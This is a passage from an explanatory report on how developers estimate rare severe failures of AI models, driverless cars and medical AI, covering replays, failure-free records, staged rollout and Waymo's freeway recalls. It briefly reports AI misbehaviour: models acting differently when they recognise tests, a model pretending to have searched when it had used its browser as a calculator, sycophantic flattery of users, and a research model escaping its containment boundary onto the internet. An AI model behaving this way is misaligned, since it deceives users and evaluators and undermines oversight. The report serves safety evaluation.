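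Forecasting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it was about as accurate overall as the replays, because many rates barely changed. The replays were more accurate for 8 of the 11 rates that did change. Their worst error was for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The group predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

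Replays also help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Such a model might check its work more carefully during a test, so the test would underestimate p. When the group asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones. Replaying removes most of the obvious clues, though a more capable model might notice subtler ones.

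Replaying is harder for software agents, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The group had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code, a record of past responses and read-only access to network services. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the figure was only 11.6%. Even so, a plausible response can be wrong in a detail that matters. If a simulated hosting company had asked for confirmation before deleting the PocketOS database, the test would have missed the danger.

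Testers can also miss kinds of failure they have not yet identified. OpenAI's replays include an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which OpenAI found in retrospect would have caught the calculator trick before release. But that is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and no chance if it depends on a new ability that nobody had used in the old conversations.

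## What failure-free operation proves

Once a system is in use, its record is also evidence. A driverless car that covers millions of miles without killing anyone has coped with every situation it met, including ones no tester thought of. How much this proves depends mostly on how rare the failure has to be. In this section, severe harm means a fatal road or air crash.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same chance f of a fatal failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. In the terms of the opening formula, f corresponds to p × q, because the record shows only the mistakes that the safeguards failed to stop. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

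(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−fn)

If a car fails at a rate of f per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So a car needs about 3/f failure-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below f. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only about 4 million injury-free miles.

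A car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. A car twice as safe would still have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

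### One failure in a billion hours

Under the rule of three, showing that aircraft meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours requires three billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need about 340 years to accumulate them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a failure rate at this limit would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours over the fleet's whole working life, a thirtieth of the failure-free hours needed to show that it meets the limit.

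They reached a similar conclusion by another route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program, and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

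Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault.

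A developer's good record helps only a little. If all n of its earlier products met the target, and the observer had no prior opinion of its methods, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, or 92% after ten successes. Independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so running several side by side helps less than engineers might hope. Mathematical proofs cover a description of the system, which may not match the real system. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would improve confidence, but not by nearly enough. A system might be that reliable, but nobody could know until it had been in use for a very long time.

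Aviation regulators have faced this problem for decades. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, admitting that it could not check the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level". Standards for airliner software require good development practice but don't require developers to demonstrate a specific failure rate.

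The alternative is to design the plant or vehicle so that its safety does not depend on such a number. British nuclear guidance at the time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the software has to act. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, which is practical to test. Any further reduction in risk has to come from separate protection.

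### Starting from a belief one can defend

A car that passes a test at the 95% confidence level can have well under a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose 10 of 100 new designs are a hundred times safer than human drivers and the other 90 are slightly worse than human drivers. If each design drove 275 million miles, nearly all of the 10 would finish without a failure, but so would four or five of the 90. Only about two in three of the designs that passed would be safe.

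Bayesian statistics combines the test result with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. When a test produces no failures, the invented parts of the prior can determine the conclusion.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can defend. The result is the least favourable one across all full priors consistent with that part. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND example. The assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and makes no claim about the remaining 10% of the prior.

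With no deaths, the worst case is simple. There is a 90% chance that the car is exactly a hundred times safer, and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than a human driver, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from a car that meets the target. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car. Over 69 million miles, the safe car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the other has a 47% chance. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by 2.1, to 19 to 1, which is 95%. The general formula is

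n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (f − ε)

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the rate the assessor believes the car achieves, and f is the rate to be demonstrated.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no further evidence, so the remaining question is whether that belief was justified.

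Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify these by ordinary methods, then check how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving could strengthen the belief. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence requires eight earlier systems, all of them successful, and no such record exists for driverless cars a hundred times safer than people. Other drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect car, so the rate of all deaths in its crashes may never fall to a hundredth of the human rate.

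By the same calculation, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the assessor's stated belief allows for a car so good that it would almost never kill anyone. If that were the only alternative to an unsafe car, a death would be strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

New software also weakens the evidence. Suppose one version has driven the 69 million miles and the developer is 99% sure the next version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version still needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, or about 170 million if the developer is only 80% sure. The same figures apply to moving the car to a new city.

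### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven about as far as the RAND calculation requires. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

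The human figure comes from police reports and official mileage data for the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

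The gains differ a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over the driver behind it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body for American car insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, it covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Its researchers also read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of them to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, but only 35% less often in San Francisco, and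 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small.

Critics mostly object to the comparison with the average driver, who may be drunk, distracted or in an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that such figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, which new cars driven by people also have. Insurance data partly weaken this argument, because over 25 million miles Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The insurer Swiss Re did that study with Waymo, however. Nobody has yet made a good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

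According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has also argued that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. This matters for severe harm because a system with a low average rate can still have a rare and very dangerous flaw. The institute's president, David Harkey, said current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate comparable crash rates for them.

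### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death figure because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The table shows why, using the rule of three and its extensions to give the 95% upper confidence bound on Waymo's death rate for different numbers of deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

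| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Rate is below (per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Only a record with no deaths would show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers on this measure. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts a death in a two-car crash once, although both cars were involved. A fair benchmark for crashes involving Waymo cars would allow for that.

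The figures for serious injuries offer better, if indirect, evidence. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Any fatal crashes are among those three, so Waymo's cars could match the human death rate only if nearly all of them were fatal. In an earlier study, Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, but the evidence falls short of the 95% confidence usual for such claims.

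A count this small is sensitive to gaps in the data. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks it as unknown if it cannot get the report before publication. If two unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91% instead of 95%.

### Missing detail and shared causes

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how missing details in operational data affect conservative Bayesian inference. Their example is a safety monitor that either lets a car's plan go ahead or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but many logs would record only that it failed. If there are no failures, the missing detail doesn't affect the inference.

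After one failure, the amount of further evidence needed can depend heavily on whether the log records the type of failure. In one of the paper's cases, an assessor whose log gives the type needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor whose log does not. If the first assessor also cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough. As with the death in Zhao's example, a single error then proves that the monitor is not the good one. The less detailed log therefore makes the system look safer, even though the assessor is trying to be cautious.

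The infinite requirement is an extreme result, because real monitors make both kinds of error and an assessor can usually find evidence of that. In practice, operators should record the type of each failure. An assessor who doesn't know the types should calculate the result for every possible combination and use the worst one.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as the failure-free run gets longer. This is because a very long run without failures might only mean that conditions have stayed easy.

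Cars in a fleet share software, so it is doubtful that their failures are independent. Suppose the danger is a faulty update that makes thousands of cars fail on the same afternoon. Each update is then one trial, however many miles the cars drive between updates. If a company has released 50 updates without such a failure, then by the rule of three we can conclude only that the chance of one in the next update is below about 6%.

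## Expanding deployment in stages

A company can keep a faulty update from disabling every computer at once by sending it to a few first. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike instead sent a new configuration file to its customers' Windows computers all at once. Its software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed again every time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

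The cause was an ordinary bug, but a company could release a faulty AI model in the same way. Severe harm here means a road death, or a single fault that disables a large part of a fleet or of a country's computers.

### What a stage consists of

Each stage limits how many people or machines a new system can affect. It also needs monitoring that would detect problems, a criterion for expanding further that the operator sets in advance, and a way to return to the previous state. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes the aim as expanding on "measurable gates, not optimism". A United Nations regulation requires carmakers to have a system for managing software updates, but it lets them choose how to roll the updates out.

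CrowdStrike's monitoring worked, since the company found the fault and withdrew the file within about an hour. But nothing limited how many computers received the file, and those that had already crashed were hard to recover. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Staged deployment is best at catching faults that are frequent and show up immediately. Suppose a service handles 10 million trips a week, and the operator first uses a new version for 1% of them, or 100,000 trips, for one week.

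| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that the stage reveals it | Failures in the first full week if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 trip in 100,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 trip in 1,000,000 | 10% | 10 |

The operator can improve the odds of catching a fault by making the stage longer or larger, but more failures will then occur during it. A stage also provides little evidence about conditions it does not include. A week of driving in dry weather does not test driving in snow, and a short stage will not catch faults whose effects take months to appear, such as missed tumours.

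### How far a clean record reaches

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give a mathematical way to decide how quickly an operator may expand when a stage goes well. They calculate how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, such as 5%, and call that amount of future operation the confidence horizon. They don't try to prove that the system meets a target failure rate over its whole life, which for driverless cars takes hundreds of millions of miles.

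The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference in which the assessor has to justify only one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 92%, a period without mishaps supports 95% confidence that the next period, about five times as long, will also be free of them.

Suppose 100 systems have each run for a year, and 8 of them have dangerous faults. The worst case for the next five years is a fault that causes a mishap about once every 2.7 years. A much more severe fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a much milder one would probably cause none in the next five years. On average, 5.5 of the 8 faulty systems get through the first year without a mishap, which leaves 97.5 systems with clean records. About 4.7 of those, or just under 5%, will have a mishap over the next five years.

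Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior confidence an assessor needs for longer and shorter horizons. The table gives their figures for 95% confidence that no mishaps will occur.

| Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults | Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record | Further time if the fleet grows at a constant rate, as a multiple of the time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
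| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.73 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.32 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

An assessor who is only 50% sure that a system is safe may extend its operation by a fifth of the time it has already run. To extend it by a hundred times that period, the assessor must already be about 95% sure, so the clean record adds almost nothing. Confidence over such long periods has to come from how the engineers built and verified the system.

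### Why growth shortens the horizon

The middle column counts operation, for instance in car-years, and a growing fleet uses up car-years faster. Suppose a company adds 100 cars a year at a steady pace. After t years, its fleet has accumulated 100 × t²/2 = 50t² car-years, because the early cars have run longest. After two years that is 200 car-years. With 92% prior confidence, the record supports another 1,000, for a total of 1,200. The fleet reaches that total when 50t² = 1,200, which is after 4.9 years. The horizon is therefore 2.9 years away, not ten. In general, if a clean record supports k times as much further operation, the horizon is

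(√(k + 1) − 1) × time elapsed

For k = 5 this gives √6 − 1, or 1.45, whether the company adds 100 cars a year or 10,000.

Speeding up production shortens the horizon. After five years of steady growth, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then doubles its output, the horizon falls to 5.8 years, and if it quadruples its output, to 4.5 years. The horizon recovers as the larger fleet collects evidence, provided that nothing goes wrong. If a fleet doubles every year, its total operation also roughly doubles every year, reaching six times its present total about 2.6 years later. The horizon for such a fleet therefore never exceeds about 2.6 years, however long it runs without a mishap.

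Bishop and colleagues consider a pilot in which five vehicles run for two years. If the fleet stayed at five, the clean record would support ten more years of operation. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, that horizon drops to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. The intermediate step gives the company more time to react to what it learns from the new vehicles.

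Bishop and colleagues think 92% prior confidence could be reasonable for a heavy truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, where a simple, well-verified monitor can stop the machine. They do not expect it for cars on public roads, whose learned software almost certainly has some faults. For those cars, the calculation is only an approximation that holds for a short early period. An assessor with 80% prior confidence who wants 90% confidence in no mishaps could run one test car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. Those 13 car-months would support another 39 car-months, or about four months with nine cars.

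The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A single mishap eliminates the confidence gained so far. That is a sensible response to an early crash, but it makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet, which will have some crashes even if it is acceptably safe.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, rejects this approach for public roads. In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that expanding deployment because testing has been free of mishaps exposes road users to undue risk, as does relying on arguments that a system is "probably perfect."

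Suppose ten driverless cars each cover 50,000 miles in their first year, and kill about 11 people per 100 million miles, ten times the rate for human drivers. The expected number of deaths is 0.055, so there is about a 95% chance that the cars kill no one that year. Deploying only ten cars keeps the total expected harm small, but everyone who meets them faces ten times the usual risk, and a year without a death would not distinguish these cars from perfectly safe ones.

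Koopman thinks phased release of software updates has the same problem, since each new version starts with little evidence of its own. For example, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the recall that followed covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the millions of miles driven by earlier versions were no evidence that the update was free of it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it.

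Koopman proposes basing expansion on the strength of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough, rather than on the number of miles driven without incident. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner would base the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. During use, engineers attach a measurable indicator to each claim in the argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). For example, if the claim is that a car recognises closed lanes, the indicator might be the number of times a car enters one. A single entry would undermine the claim and require an explanation, even if nobody was hurt.

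Cars enter closed lanes far more often than they kill people, so indicators give warnings much sooner than deaths do. But indicators cover only the claims somebody thought to make, and some members of the public still have to be the first to encounter the cars. Koopman doesn't oppose limiting early use, and Edge Case Research, the company where he and Wagner worked, had earlier recommended restricted operation and phased deployment to manage risk. But he objects to treating an uneventful first phase as proof. Bishop and colleagues accept much of this, and present their formulas as one way to use operating experience in a safety argument.

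### Carrying evidence into a new setting

Most expansion also puts a system in a new setting, such as another city or season. Companies and regulators then tend to count all the evidence from the old setting or none of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a method for counting part of it. The method starts with the assessor stating how strongly they believe that the new setting is no worse than the old one.

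In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They divide driving into short episodes called scenarios. The assessor estimates that 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer are adverse, for instance because of rain or darkness, and is therefore 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The method finds the lowest confidence in that claim that is consistent with these beliefs and a record free of failures.

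After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. The same increase would take about 120 more summer scenarios without a failure. Further winter driving adds little, because it can't show whether summer is no worse than winter.

The example moves the car from harder conditions to easier ones. A company expanding from city streets to freeways could hardly be 90% confident that the new setting is no worse, since speeds are higher and roadworks look different. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. A developer who changes the software and the setting together would need a separate argument for each.

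### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo faced both kinds of change on American freeways. It had years of experience on city streets when it opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. These were five of Waymo's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

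Waymo gave its own account of the spring incidents in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Most of the later dates come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
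| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and begins to reopen freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
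| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo from its freeways |

Waymo traced the May incidents to cars that failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software improved recognition, gave roadworks higher priority and slowed cars that appeared to be in them. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. After the ban, it stopped freeway rides in every state. It was still working on a new fix in November, when it again recalled the fleet, which had grown to 4,488 vehicles.

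Staging limited the harm. Waymo could close the freeways without stopping its service on city streets, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. This is weak evidence that such incidents are harmless, because eleven without an injury rule out, at 95% confidence, only an injury rate above about one in four. Whether anyone is hurt depends largely on whether a worker is standing in the lane. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that events such as driving past a stopped school bus are safety incidents even when nobody is injured, and driving among road workers surely is too.

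Staging failed as a way of deciding when to go on. Waymo's filing describes the June changes but sets no limit on how often a car may enter a closed lane. The count in the November recall begins on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeways began to reopen. If no car entered a closed lane in those 14 weeks, Bishop and colleagues' method would have supported another 70 weeks at a constant level of traffic given 92% prior confidence that the fix was complete, but less than three weeks given 50%. There were eight incidents in about the next five weeks. Two earlier rounds of incidents in a few weeks, with different causes, were a reason to start with a prior confidence nearer to 50%.

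A slower return might have exposed the problem with fewer incidents. Eight incidents in 37 days across five areas is about one every four or five days, or about one every 23 days in a single area with a fifth of the traffic. By the rule of three, a trial of about ten weeks in that area would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one incident. The trial would have to be longer if incidents come in clusters, as they did on 5 and 9 November.

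Waymo's retreat to a narrower deployment also worked only in part. On 6 November it narrowed its operations to keep its cars away from closures, but three days later three cars drove into closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Two days after that, the state stopped Waymo's freeway driving. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. Waymo can't relax that criterion by itself. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which can provide evidence about the next fix without relying entirely on the software to keep the public safe.

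### Releasing general AI models in stages

Developers of general AI models also release them step by step. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and watched for misuse between releases. Today a developer is more likely to offer one model to a small share of its users and then to the rest.

The criterion for expanding a deployment can also be a weak point. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and withdrew it a few days later. Shah and colleagues would class this as misalignment, but a mistake could pass the same test just as easily, since a user who receives a confident but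 wrong drug dose may rate the answer highly.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a rule requiring it to review a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. Staff use is a sensible intermediate stage because the company can see what happens and withdraw access at once, and its employees know that the model is new. But employees of an AI company mostly ask for help with code and research, so they may never see the mistakes that a model makes with a patient or a tenant.

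Staff use also limits the number of people exposed more than it limits the stakes, because an agent with access to a company's code and computers can do great damage from inside. Research use has the same weakness, and the boundary around a stage is itself a safeguard that can fail. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access.

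A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, although this doesn't restore a database that the model has already deleted. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot recall the copies. A developer that intends to publish the weights can first offer the model as a service and look for mistakes while it can still switch the model off.

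Expanding by number of users also leaves a gap, because the first 1% of customers may include a hospital or a grid operator, whose use is as dangerous as any in the last stage. Shah and colleagues recommend starting with low-stakes uses and moving to high-stakes ones. For a general model, that means expanding what the model may do separately from who may use it. A developer could let the first customers use a new agent only on test copies of their systems, then allow changes to live systems once the agent has a track record on the copies.

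## Trial use under human supervision in medicine

Hospitals can expand an AI's role in steps, gathering evidence at each one while clinicians still make or check the decisions. Severe harm here means an error that repeats across many patients before anyone notices, for example when software keeps renewing a drug for everyone whose kidneys can no longer clear it.

| Step | What the AI does | What stops a mistake | What the step can reveal |
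|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Gives answers that the hospital records but does not use | Nobody acts on the answers | Errors on local patients and data |
| Advice | Shows its answer to a clinician | The clinician's judgement | How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice |
| Reviewed action | Prepares the action, and a clinician checks every case | The reviewer | How often reviewers disagree with the AI |
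| Limited autonomy | Acts alone on a defined class of cases | Rules that pass hard cases to people, and spot checks | Faults frequent enough to appear in the spot checks |

Software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself is at the last step. Many products skip the first one.

### What a silent trial can catch

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a hospital records company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Few had checked it on their own patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the scores the model gave each patient every 15 minutes with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

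Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and only one in eight of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. A hospital that ran the model silently for a few months would have found this out before any nurse had to answer an alarm.

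Epic revised the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis onset, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. A model that uses those orders can learn to warn doctors of infections they already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in about 77,000 hospital stays in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic's model distinguished patients with sepsis from others 87% of the time using data from the whole stay. That fell to 62% using only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

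In a silent trial, a correct warning can also look like a false alarm if a doctor treats an infection early and sepsis never develops. Because staff don't see the AI's answers, the trial cannot show whether staff would follow the answers, ignore them or stop checking for themselves.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Randomised trials can measure how advice affects patients. One of the largest for any medical AI is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, whose final results Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, the Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The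 software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers first checked safety on 80,033 women, to confirm that detection had not declined. The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
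|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support met this criterion.

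AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers the extra detections a genuine benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial has not yet shown an effect on deaths.

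The results are much weaker evidence about rare, serious misses. The trial cannot rule out an 18% rise in interval cancers, which would be about 320 extra cases per million women. Interval cancers also include some that were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms for 119 interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37. At that rate, MASAI would contain about 25 visible misses with AI and 29 without, too few for a useful comparison. A fault that affected one woman in 100,000 would have had a 59% chance of affecting nobody in the AI arm, and a single case would not have stood out among the other 81 interval cancers.

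A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial also gives no miss rate for software working alone. Both versions of Transpara in the comparison cited above gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms with lower scores.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying to move an AI from acting under human review to acting with limited autonomy. The state set aside its rule that only licensed people may prescribe, and since January 2026 patients there have been able to renew certain prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, a health technology company. The software can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

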